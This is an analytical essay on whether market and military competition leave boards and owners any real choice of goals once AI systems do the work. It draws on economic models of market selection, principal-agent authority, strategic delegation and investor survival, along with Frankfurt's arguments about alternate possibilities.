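# Whether competition leaves people any real choice of goals when AI does the work

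## What counts as setting a goal under competition

Firms and governments are giving AI systems more of the work that people used to do, and a common reassurance is that people will still set the goals. The value of that reassurance depends on how much choice of goals an organization already had. A firm that must earn a profit to stay in business may have little choice, and so may a state that must match its rivals' armies. Economists have long argued over how far markets force firms to maximize profit, and scholars of international relations have a similar argument about states and security. People who do an organization's work can also influence it by how they do the work, by refusing to do it, or by leaving. If AI systems do the work instead, choosing the goals may be most of the influence people have left.

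Suppose a freight company would earn $1 million a year if it closed its depot in the town where it began, and would lose $1 million a year if it kept the depot open. Its competitors have all moved to cheaper sites, and the company has no reserves and no lender. The directors are attached to the town and would like to keep the depot. An AI system sets the company's prices, plans its routes and signs its contracts, and the board has to give it an objective. "Maximize profit, but keep the depot" would ruin the company within a year or two, so the board tells the system to maximize profit.

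It is unclear whether the board has set a goal. The board voted, and the AI system will carry out its instruction, but any directors who wanted the company to survive would have given the same instruction, whatever they thought of the town.

Part of the difficulty is that "goal" covers several things. A *final goal* is what a person, firm or state wants for its own sake. An *instructed objective* is the target given to a manager or an AI system. *Execution* is everything the manager or system does to reach that target. In the freight company, the directors' final goal includes the welfare of the town, the instructed objective is profit, and execution covers the prices, routes and contracts. A second board whose directors care only about profit would give the same instruction, and the AI system would carry it out in the same way. In this market, the difference between what the two boards want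 therefore has no effect on the company.

### Formal and real authority

Boards could lose control of decisions long before AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Everyone in that chain may still have the formal authority to refuse.

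Their explanation is information. In their model a principal (a board, say) and an agent (a manager) face several possible projects that look alike at first, some of them harmful. The principal learns what each project would yield with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by spending effort. An informed principal picks her favourite project. An uninformed principal with an informed agent accepts the agent's proposal, because she would risk something worse by choosing for herself. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is

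*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − (her cost of getting informed),

where *B* is what her favourite project would bring her and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favourite. A high *α* means that their interests largely coincide.

Suppose the board is informed 10% of the time and the agent 90%. The agent effectively decides in 81% of cases, the board in 10%, and the remaining 9% end in inaction. The board still collects about 83% of *B* before its own costs if *α* is 0.9, but only about half if *α* is 0.5. It loses the same amount of real authority in both cases, but gives up far more of *B* when the agent wants something different.

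In the model, a small increase in *E* is worth (1 − *αe*)·*B* to the board per unit of probability, so the board gains less from studying the question as the agent becomes better informed and as its interests come closer to the board's. Applied to AI, this implies that a board with a capable and well-aligned system has good reason to stop checking. Aghion and Tirole list other pressures with the same effect, including overload and urgency, and give the example of outside directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have time only to approve it.

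Only part of this applies to AI. Much of the model concerns motivation. A human subordinate works harder at finding good projects if the boss is unlikely to overrule him, so the boss may gain by staying ignorant. An AI system probably doesn't need that encouragement. But the information gap doesn't depend on motivation, and it could be much wider between a board and an AI system than between a board and a manager.

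Formal authority can also have some effect when its holder knows little. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the projects would do the principal real harm and the agent can supply evidence that she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has shown her which project is harmful. This lets her avoid the worst project, though she still cannot pick the best one.

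The principal in this model always knows what she wants but not which project would achieve it, so the model describes a loss of control over execution. It is relevant to the choice of the goal only where that choice also depends on facts the board does not have, such as whether the company could afford to keep its depot.

### Single exits and multiple exits

The freight board has a different problem. Perfect information would not help, because a fully informed board would give the same instruction. The AI system has not gained real authority over the goal, because it did not choose profit either.

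The philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis described this kind of situation in 1972. According to Mäki's *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, Latsis identified "situational determinism" as the core principle of neoclassical economics: an agent's circumstances determine its behaviour, and its inner workings do not matter. In a *single-exit situation*, the agent has only one option, and behaviour becomes "a matter of reaction instead of action". In a *multiple-exit situation*, the agent has several options, so explaining what it does requires knowing how it thinks or, if it is an organization, how it works inside.

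Langlois, in *Rationality in economics* (2016), asks which exit a spectator will use to leave a sports stadium. The spectator could in principle use any of them, but a typical and reasonable one will use the exit nearest the seat. This prediction depends on the spectator's goal as well as the stadium's layout, since someone hoping to meet a friend at the far gate would walk past the nearest exit. Economic models work the same way. In *Why Are There Firms?* (1981), Langlois writes that the "givens" of the situation determine behaviour together with the assumption that agents maximize. Such a model starts from a goal and derives an action. Showing that circumstances also dictate the goal requires a reason why a firm could not want something else.

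Under perfect competition, many small firms sell an identical product, none of them can influence the price, and newcomers can enter freely. Entry drives the price down to the lowest cost at which anyone can produce, including an ordinary return on capital, so no surplus remains to pay for other aims. If the price and the lowest cost are both $10, a firm that spends an extra 20 cents a unit on cleaner production loses 20 cents on every unit it sells. Even owners who aren't greedy have to give up the cleaner production or gradually lose their capital.

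*Selection* is the process by which firms or states that do worse in competition shrink, fail or pass into other hands, whatever they intended. It limits *discretion*, the range of goals or actions a decision-maker can choose among while keeping their position and staying in business. Under perfect competition discretion is close to zero, though an owner with outside wealth can keep a loss-making depot open until the money runs out. Formal models of selection under less extreme conditions give more varied results.

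When constraints are this tight, who is in charge explains very little about which goal is set. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarizes their view that the explanation then lies in the environment, and that an observer can attribute interests to whoever holds a position without knowing anything about that person's psychology. New directors at the freight company would give the same instruction.

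The economists quoted here give no grounds for assuming that most real firms are in this position. Latsis criticised situational determinism. On Mäki's account, he thought it had stopped producing new predictions, and he favoured a rival approach that looked inside the firm. Langlois calls the firm of neoclassical theory a black box and warns that it is very different from real business organizations. He adds that economists mostly ignore this warning when they discuss public policy, and apply statements about the theoretical firm directly to IBM or General Motors. Perfect competition is therefore best used to illustrate what having no choice would look like.

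### Three tests

A board can lack a choice of goals because it would not survive using one, because using one would change nothing, or because it does not know what it is choosing between. Each needs a separate question:

1. *Survival.* Could the holder of the right adopt another goal and survive?
2. *Difference.* Would a changed goal change what the organization does?
3. *Understanding.* Does the holder understand enough to choose?

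The survival test measures how much discretion the company and its directors each have. A firm with a comfortable monopoly could pay for the depot for decades, but its shareholders might dismiss a board that tried to do so.

The survival test alone is too easy to pass. If the old depot were the cheapest site, the board could replace "maximize profit" with "serve the town" at no risk, because the trucks would run as before. An alternative goal therefore counts only if it passes both the survival test and the difference test. A goal also fails the difference test if the AI system pursues some target of its own. The board could then be free to choose any goal but have no real authority, because its instruction would not affect what the system does.

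In *Rationality in economics*, Langlois makes a distinction that helps in applying the understanding test. Parametric knowledge concerns the value of some quantity in a problem whose shape is clear, while structural knowledge concerns the shape of the problem itself. A board that does not know whether the depot costs $2 million or $3 million lacks parametric knowledge. A board that has never considered that customers might pay more for local service, or that the town might buy the building, lacks structural knowledge. Structural ignorance is more dangerous here, because a board that wrongly believes it has a single exit will behave exactly as if it had one. If the board also relies on the AI system to tell it which goals the company could afford, it accepts the system's view of how much discretion it has without being able to check it, just as it does with the system's other proposals.

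All three tests are matters of degree. A firm might be able to spend 1% of its revenue on something other than profit but not 5%, and a director might understand the main options without being able to follow the details. The freight board, as described, passes the difference test, since keeping the depot would plainly change what the company does, but it fails the survival test.

### Control without alternatives

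On a rival view, the survival test is too strict. If the directors sincerely want profit, then profit is their goal, even though the market would have ruined them for choosing anything else. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) supports this view by arguing against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise.

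In one of Frankfurt's cases, a man called Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts only because of his earlier decision. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. Jones could arguably still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so a second case removes that option. A man named Black wants Jones to act in a certain way. If Jones were about to decide otherwise, Black would use hypnosis or manipulate his brain to make him decide as Black wishes. Jones decides that way unprompted, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems fully responsible even though he had no alternative. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that Black's role could be played by "natural forces involving no will or design at all", a description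 that would fit a competitive market fairly well.

Frankfurt instead proposes a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. This distinguishes the two boards that looked identical from outside. The directors who love profit made it their objective because they wanted to, so they cannot use the market as an excuse. That excuse is available to the directors who would have kept the depot, because they gave their instruction only to avoid ruin. The argument therefore preserves a basis for praise and blame even when people have only one option.

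Frankfurt's argument does not show that people without alternatives have control. He says of Jones in the second case, "What action he performs is not up to him." Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), takes the examples to separate responsibility from control, so one can agree that responsibility need not require control. To conclude that people can have control without alternatives, one would also have to claim that endorsing a goal is a way of controlling it. This claim has some merit, since the profit-loving directors' wishes do produce their instruction. But people who are told that they will still set the goals presumably want to be able to change those goals when they turn out badly. By then they no longer endorse the goals, so endorsement can't give them control.

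Philosophers also dispute whether Jones lacks alternatives. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the common reply that Black needs an early sign of what Jones is about to decide, and that Jones could have avoided giving it. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example designed to withstand objections of this general kind from David Widerker and Robert Kane.

A firm is left with a much more substantial alternative than an early sign, because nothing intervenes before the board votes. The directors can keep the depot and go bankrupt, or wind the company up in good order, so they are closer to the Jones who could have defied the threat. Black's arrangement is a better model of the industry as a whole, because whatever each board decides, the firms still trading some years later will be the ones that pursued profit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas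 and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar prediction about AI, that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who do not. A director can therefore refuse to take part, but refusing will not change how freight moves.

### The claim under examination

The pessimistic claim is that competition fixes the goal, so the right to set it is worthless. On this view, selection removes any firm that pursues something other than profit and any state that neglects military advantage. Whoever has formal authority over the goal must choose the one that lets the organization survive, or lose the organization. A person who keeps that choice while AI systems do everything else therefore has authority in name only, because the choice doesn't affect what the organization does. This reasoning is sound for the freight company, because the example is built to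 leave only one option. For actual firms and states, it holds only to the extent that selection is that strict, "profit" or "security" is definite enough to determine what they do, and nobody can change the rules under which they compete.

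## Which goals market selection favours in formal models

The freight company had no choice because of how the example was set up. Economists have asked how much choice firms have when they differ, earnings fluctuate and investors decide whom to fund. They usually start from the claim that competition makes firms behave *as if* they were maximizing profit, whatever their managers are trying to do.

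### The "as if" argument

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) gives an early version of the selection argument. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has filling stations. An economist who knows which road that is can still predict where the traffic will be later. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every businessman insists that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used little labour will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm will end up using less labour than before.

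In this account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one. Alchian compares competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. The freight company could therefore have kept its depot if its rivals had wasted as much money on something else. It was in trouble because they had all moved to cheaper sites.

Luck also affects which companies survive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may have had the right goal, or it may have been lucky.

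Milton Friedman (1953) went further, arguing that economists could assume businesses maximize returns because this assumption summarized the conditions for survival. In the central passage, quoted in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), he wrote that businesses that behave consistently with maximizing returns prosper and expand, while the others lose resources and can continue only with money from outside.

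This needs stronger assumptions than Alchian's argument. Some firms must hit on the profit-maximizing behaviour, by design or by accident, and competition must be tight enough that anything much worse leads to losses. Stephen Enke made the condition about competition explicit in 1951, requiring firms to compete actively "rather than constituting a number of isolated monopolies" (quoted in Luo, *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, 2009). Alchian was more cautious than either of them. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both sides of the later debate value his article, evolutionary economists as a revival of their approach and mainstream economists as a defence of maximization.

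No firm in Luo's model tries to maximize anything. One firm enters the industry in each period with its own cost and demand curves and a randomly drawn output, which it keeps for as long as it exists. It adds any profits to its wealth and leaves when its wealth turns negative. If firms are tiny relative to the market, entry is cheap and enough time passes, the survivors are very probably firms that happen to produce close to their profit-maximizing output. They also need the most efficient technology and the most favourable demand. The result relies on an endless stream of entrants, in which a nearly ideal firm always has some chance of turning up, so it applies much less to an industry that few firms can enter.

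None of these arguments requires firms to want profit. A company whose directors care about a town can survive if they happen to do what profit-seeking directors would have done. But their goal then fails the difference test, because the company runs as it would have without that goal.

### Growth from retained earnings

Sidney Winter (1964, 1971), and later Richard Nelson and Winter (1982), worked out one way selection could work. In it, firms pay for growth out of their own earnings, so the most profitable grow fastest and come to dominate. In the 1982 model, as Luo summarizes it, prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology.

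Suppose two firms each earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other spends 2 percentage points on a cause its owners care about and reinvests the remaining 8%. If they start out equal, after 50 years the first firm will be 2.5 times as large as the second, and the second will be about 47 times its original size. This kind of selection reduces the slower firm's share of the industry, but does not close it down unless the faster firm's growth pushes the price below what the slower one needs to cover its costs.

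Fixed prices are therefore a strong assumption, and Nelson and Winter knew that the ranking of firms by profitability might change with market conditions. Blume and Easley let prices move. In their basic model, each owner has one firm and cannot borrow money or invest in other firms. A firm has to buy its inputs with money kept from its last sales. Owners foresee prices correctly and divide their revenue between consumption and reinvestment.

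Selection favours profit maximizers here under certain conditions. If two equally patient owners have the same technology, and one maximizes profit while the other keeps falling short of the maximum by more than some fixed proportion, the second owner's share of capital goes to zero. A more patient owner can make up for worse decisions by reinvesting more. A firm that is the only producer of some good survives however badly it chooses, because the good's price would rise without limit as the firm's output shrank.

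Profit maximizers can also lose. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms use the same input to make two goods, *x* and *y*. From one unit of input they produce:

| Firm | Units of *x* | Units of *y* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 can jointly outdo either of the others. If they split the input 90 to 10, they make more of both goods than firm 3 would. But when consumers want *x* and *y* in nearly fixed proportions, prices swing widely. Whenever firm 1 grows too large, it makes so much *x* that the price collapses and the firm makes a loss. When the goods are complementary enough, Blume and Easley's simulations end with only the inefficient firms, 3 and 4, left. In another simulation, a newcomer with firm 1's technology enters a market that contains only firms 3 and 4, and loses everything even if it starts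 with a third of the capital.

The example does not require firms 3 and 4 to maximize profit, so firms with other goals could drive out firms that do. It relies on goods that consumers will hardly substitute for one another, and a merger of firms 1 and 2 would reverse the outcome. Such cases are probably unusual, but the example shows that the "as if" argument does not hold by logic alone.

### When investors choose whom to fund

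In another version of Friedman's argument, investors withhold capital from unprofitable firms. Blume and Easley add a capital market to their model and find that, with perfect foresight, nobody funds a firm that neglects profit. Such firms never operate, so there are none for selection to eliminate.

Selection happens only if some investors are wrong, and competition then acts on the investors. A firm that neglects profit lasts as long as the people who favour it keep their wealth, which they may well do. Blume and Easley construct a case with two investors. One always forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, while the other puts an eighth of his money into an inefficient technology. The better forecaster ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with about 99.94% of it, because his forecasts are wrong as long as the other investor is distorting prices. In their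 examples, an investor who could also anticipate the effects of other people's mistakes would win, but Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that markets contain such people.

### Why firms that maximize dividends fail

Blume and Easley's firms face no random shocks. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, add random shocks and conclude, contrary to Friedman, that every profit-maximizing firm eventually goes bankrupt.

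In their model a firm starts with capital *y*. Its earnings fluctuate from moment to moment, with an average of *m* a year and a variance of *s*. The owner can withdraw money at any time, for himself or for investors, but cannot put it back. The firm's capital at time *t* is

*Y*(*t*) = *y* + *X*(*t*) − *W*(*t*),

where *X* is everything the firm has earned so far and *W* is everything the owner has withdrawn. The firm fails when *Y* reaches zero.

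"Profit" here means the expected value of all withdrawals, discounted at the market rate of interest. A firm that maximized its discounted earnings instead, an alternative Dutta and Radner considered, would never pay its investors anything, because every withdrawal brings bankruptcy closer.

A dollar kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses and may help it grow, but each additional dollar does less good than the one before. At some level of capital, *b*, a dollar is worth as much outside the firm as inside. The profit-maximizing policy is to pay out nothing while capital is below *b* and to pay out everything above it. Capital therefore never exceeds *b*, and each time it reaches *b*, losses may wipe it out before it returns to that level. Because the firm runs this risk repeatedly, it is certain to fail eventually, and Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to failure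 is finite.

Compare a firm that pays out a constant amount *w* each year, smaller than its average earnings. Its capital tends to grow, which makes it safer the longer it lasts. If *m* and *s* are constant, its probability of never failing is

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*].

Suppose average earnings are $1 million a year with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5%. The best barrier *b* is then about $8.4 million. A firm that starts with that much capital and maximizes dividends is sure to fail eventually. If it instead pays out a steady $500,000 a year, it has an 88% chance of lasting for ever, but the expected discounted value of its payments falls from $20 million to about $9.4 million.

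An owner's goal also makes less difference as the firm gets closer to ruin. In Dutta and Radner's model, owners choose among investments with different average returns and variances. When capital is nearly gone, an owner who wants dividends chooses the same investments as one who cares only about survival, and withdraws nothing. The two behave differently only when they have reserves.

Dutta and Radner argue that only the marginal firm, the one that can barely offer the market return, must maximize profit to attract investors. A more productive firm can offer that return without maximizing profit. Suppose a project could return $1.50 in present value for every dollar invested and the market requires $1.20. In one of their examples, the founder makes the same investments as a profit maximizer would but gives investors 80% of what that firm would have paid out. He keeps the other 20% in the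 business, whereas a profit-maximizing founder would have taken it for himself. Investors still get the $1.20 the market requires, and the firm may still have reserves when an otherwise identical profit-maximizing firm goes bankrupt.

If both kinds of firm keep entering the market, the number of profit maximizers settles around a constant level while the firms that never fail accumulate, so the maximizers' share falls to zero. Dutta and Radner find an exception if competitors could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then never have to accept less than the maximum, and only profit maximizers would get funding. Any delay in copying restores the main result, although a shorter delay leaves founders a smaller surplus.

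The theorem undermines the claim that selection *must* favour profit maximization, but it is a poor guide to what will happen over a few decades. The dividend-maximizing firm in the numerical example lasts about 120 years on average. If ten such firms and one that never fails entered every year, the number of maximizers in business would eventually level off at about 1,200, and the firms that never fail would need roughly 1,200 years to match that number.

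The theorem is also about the number of firms, and a firm's bankruptcy does not ruin investors who have already collected their dividends. They can put the money into another profit-maximizing firm. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram (1992) in which most firms aim at survival, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. The model also leaves out takeovers. A company with large reserves is an obvious target, and Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover could limit how much a firm accumulates.

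Dutta and Radner leave open what the surviving owners want. Selection in their model favours owners who limit how much money they take out of the firm, whatever they use it for. Owners who cared about a depot could keep it, provided that its cost and their other withdrawals together stayed below average earnings. If they spent everything above *b* on the depot, their firm would fail just as surely as one that paid it out as dividends.

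### Objectives that owners choose for advantage

In the models so far, owners have had to give up some profit to pursue anything else. In models of *strategic delegation*, owners give their managers an objective other than profit because doing so makes the firm more profitable. Owners first choose their managers' incentives, and the managers then compete (Meccheri and Fanti 2012). John Vickers (1985), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) and Steven Sklivas (1987) developed the idea. Economists already had explanations for why managers might chase sales at their owners' expense, and *Managerial delegation theory revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini 2017) describes the 1980s work as adding a strategic reason.

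Suppose two firms sell the same product, and their margin (price minus unit cost) equals 12 minus their total output. If one firm produces *q*, the other's most profitable output is (12 − *q*)/2. When both maximize profit, each produces 4, the margin is 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose one firm can commit to producing 6, the output a market leader would choose. Its rival's best reply is to produce 3, which leaves a margin of 3. The leader earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

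A manager who maximizes profit cannot make this commitment credibly. If the rival produced only 3, he would do better to cut his own output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to cut back to 3. The owner can fix this by basing the manager's reward on profit plus 3 for every unit sold, and adjusting the base salary so that total pay stays the same. This manager behaves as if each unit cost 3 less to make. He produces 6, a profit-maximizing rival produces 3, and the owner gets the leader's profit of 18.

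The other owner can do the same. Each owner's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between 12 and the other's bonus, so both settle on 2.4 per unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 it would earn if neither owner used a bonus. But if only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner's firm would earn 10.24, so neither has a reason to stop.

The best objective to give a manager depends on how firms compete. Sklivas finds that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they compete in quantities, as in this example, but more collusively when they compete on price. In both cases, committing to an objective works only if the rival knows what it is and believes that the owner will not secretly change it. AI systems might make such commitments easier, if a firm could prove to its competitors what objective its system had and that nobody would alter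 it.

### Selection on relative profit

Both owners in this example would like to return to earning 16 each, but selection could push them further from that if survival depends on doing better than rivals. Alchian expected firms to copy visibly successful competitors. Mark Schaffer's *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) and Fernando Vega-Redondo's *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) show what can result.

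Suppose again that each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If one raises its output to 6, the margin falls to 2, so that firm earns 12 and its rival earns 8. The expansion reduces the firm's profit by 4 and its rival's by 8. If firms copy whichever of them earned more, both will soon be producing 6, and the margin and both profits will be zero. A firm that then went back to 4 would raise its profit from zero to 8, but its rival would earn 12, so anyone comparing the two would conclude that cutting output had been a mistake.

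The algebra shows why they end up at 6. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the difference between their profits is

(12*q*₁ − *q*₁²) − (12*q*₂ − *q*₂²).

Each firm can affect only its own bracket, which is largest at an output of 6 whatever the other firm does. An output of 6 therefore beats every other output in a direct comparison. Schaffer argues that a firm with market power can gain on its rivals by hurting them more than itself, so the firm that maximizes its own profit need not be the best survivor. Vega-Redondo studies firms that copy the most profitable output and occasionally experiment at random. When experiments are rare, they spend nearly all their time, in the long run, at the output where price equals marginal cost.

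| Arrangement | Outputs | Margin | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms maximize profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One firm commits to the leader's output | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners pay a sales bonus | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| Selection on relative profit | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The owners' discretion depends on which kind of selection they face. If unit cost already includes an ordinary return on capital and a firm only has to cover its costs, an owner who earns 16 could spend all of it on a depot and stay in business. If the less profitable firm always ends up copying the other, both owners finish with nothing to spend. In this case, selection works against profit maximization but leaves owners no freer to pursue other goals.

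The sales bonus is not a free choice of goal either, because the owner's final goal is still profit and the manager's instructed objective is a means to it. An owner who wanted money to keep a depot open would offer the same bonus as one who wanted to buy a yacht, because it brings in more money for either purpose. So the fact that a manager or an AI system has an objective other than profit does not show that the owners had any discretion.

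The models leave owners some choice of goals. Selection rules out spending more than the firm can earn or raise, but the founder of an unusually productive firm, or the only producer of some good, can use part of the surplus as he likes. This freedom lasts only until competitors can copy what the firm does. Field evidence is needed to show how many real firms are in either position.

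## Whether owners' final values survive when everyone competes by the same means

A firm that has to maximize profit still pays that profit to its owners, who can spend it on anything. Suppose the freight company's directors also own it. They could close the depot, collect the $1 million a year that closing it earns, and give money to the town later. Until then they would set the same prices, run the same routes and give the AI system the same instruction as a board that cares only about profit.

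Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive, gather resources and defend them. This is a reason to doubt that selection will strip away everything except self-interest. A later essay by Christiano named the idea *strategy-stealing*. A competitor with any final goal can copy a rival's means, so competition need not remove its goal. For example, an owner who wants to fund art can pursue growth now, just as an owner who wants only growth would, and spend the proceeds on art later.

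On this argument, people could lose their jobs to AI without losing their influence. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. Carlsmith expects people to be wildly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, but notes that their values could still be competitive. However, the parent needs money to hire a guard. Strategy-stealing at best preserves people's starting shares of wealth, and someone who has always lived on wages may start with almost nothing.

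### One-time and continuing costs

The argument works best when holding a different goal costs nothing until the owner acts on it. In the previous section, two firms each earned 10% a year, and one of them spent 2 percentage points of that on a cause. Now treat them as two people's fortunes. The spender's wealth grows by a factor of 1.08 each year and her rival's by 1.10, so if they start out equal, the ratio between them after *t* years is

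(1.08/1.10)^*t*.

The ratio halves about every 38 years. If she had instead lost 10% of her wealth once and reinvested everything afterwards, the ratio would have stayed at 0.9. Within six years, the continuing cost reduces the ratio by more than the single loss would have.

Some continuing costs behave like single ones. Suppose she starts with $100 million and spends $1 million every year, however rich she becomes. At a 10% return, $10 million set aside would pay for this for ever, so in the long run she is no worse off than if she had lost $10 million at the start. This table shows her wealth as a percentage of her rival's:

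| Cost of her goal | After 10 years | After 38 years | After 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points of return every year | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 10% of her wealth, once | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| $1 million every year | 94% | 90% | 90% |

A goal of fixed size, such as keeping one depot open, is therefore much easier to sustain than one that grows with the owner's fortune. But this depends on a high enough return. At 1%, spending $1 million a year would use up everything she earned on her $100 million, and her fortune would never grow. Competition that pushes returns down makes the same depot harder to afford.

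A continuing disadvantage may also be too small to matter before the competition ends. Suppose two civilizations spread through space with self-replicating probes. One wants eventually to fill the galaxies with happy lives, while the other wants only to spread. The first civilization's probes need extra instructions for what to do once the spreading is over, and carrying them might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. If the probes could keep spreading forever, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, but cosmic expansion puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the competition ends long before then. Competition between firms has no such end point, and few owners could pursue their goals for as little as a trillionth of their income.

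### What complete markets select for

Economists have studied a similar question about investors. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) finds that among investors who choose how much to save and have the same discount factor, those who predict accurately drive out the rest. A discount factor is the weight a person gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in any allocation where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Markets produce such allocations if they are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event.

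*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates this with a simple case. Each investor has a discount factor *β*, consumes a fraction 1 − *β* of her wealth each period and invests the rest, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities she assigns them. Suppose the outcome each year is the toss of a fair coin. One investor knows the coin is fair, and an equally patient one believes that heads has a 60% chance. The second investor's wealth relative to the first's rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails, so one head and one tail multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Her relative wealth therefore falls by about 2% a year on average, roughly as fast as that of the owner who spends 2 points on her cause.

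The general rule uses a survival index,

*s* = log *β* − *I*,

where *I* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. It is the average of log(true probability / believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. In the coin example *I* is zero for the accurate investor and about 0.02 for the mistaken one. If the accurate investor has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98, the mistaken investor wins, because her patience more than makes up for her error.

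The index does not include attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why beliefs matter so much. When two investors disagree about the odds, each comes to see as impossible almost every infinite sequence of events that the other expects. In a complete market, each gives up consumption in the sequences she thinks impossible to get more in the ones she expects. If only one investor is right, only she has kept claims to consumption in the sequence that actually occurs. An investor's dislike of risk can change how quickly she loses her wealth to better forecasters, but not whether she does.

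The index also leaves out what investors want to buy. The "consumption" in these models could be paintings as easily as yachts, so in this respect the results support strategy-stealing. But buying paintings still counts as consumption, so an owner who spends a larger share of her wealth on art every year loses ground just as an impatient owner does, even if she spends it on other people. A market that selects for patience therefore also selects against goals that need steady spending now.

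The finding about risk is less robust than the one about patience. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the economy's total resources grow too quickly. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) presents a model in which the survival index does include risk aversion. An investor whose beliefs are persistently wrong can then dominate because of even slight differences in preferences. If preferences are identical, investors with accurate beliefs win, but the process is "excessively slow" in the paper's calibrations.

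Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, compare investors who differ only in their beliefs. They find that accurate forecasters are sure to win if either the economy's resources or investors' relative risk aversion stays within bounds. Otherwise the outcome depends on how forecast errors compare with attitudes to risk. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, models investors whose dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to move consumption between years. For a broad range of plausible preference values, investors with worse beliefs survive alongside better forecasters or dominate them.

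Incomplete markets can also reverse the result. In an example Blume and Easley describe, over-optimistic investors bid up asset prices. Investors with accurate beliefs see that the assets are poor value, so they save less and consume more. This is sensible by their own standards, but their wealth shrinks and the optimists come to dominate the market.

All these exceptions concern how people save and bet. None favors a particular use of wealth, so they don't refute the strategy-stealing argument for owners who are willing to wait.

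### Goals that wait

An owner who doesn't mind waiting can put off spending indefinitely. At a 10% return, she can buy $1 million worth of art today or $1.1 million worth next year. Next year she will face the same choice and postpone again.

An owner who always defers her goal behaves like someone who wants only growth, so the goal fails the difference test. To count as a goal, it needs some condition under which she would start spending, such as a date, a sum of money or the end of the competition. Once that condition is met, she falls behind as she would with any continuing cost. If she reinvests everything for 50 years and then spends 2 points a year, her wealth halves relative to her rival's every 38 years from then on.

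She might not mind falling behind. After a century of spending she would have only 16% of her rival's wealth, but about 2,200 times as much as when the spending began. If her property is secure, the gap does her no harm. But much richer rivals could change the law, outbid her for things she needs or take what she owns. An owner who fears this may never feel safe enough to start spending.

Her goal can also change in the meantime. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that whoever controls the fortune stops caring about art, perhaps because an heir or a new board takes over. After 100 years, only about 37% of such fortunes would still be controlled by people who wanted to fund art. But the expected amount available for art would grow by 8.9% a year, because the 10% return outweighs the 1% risk. Each owner could therefore have good reason to wait, even though most of the fortunes will end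 up funding something else.

This *value drift* may tend towards wanting growth for its own sake. People who spend decades pursuing growth may come to want it in this way, and Carlsmith suggests that competition could favour those who do. Such owners never have to stop accumulating. Guarding against drift also takes resources, so competitors who don't care what their successors want have an advantage.

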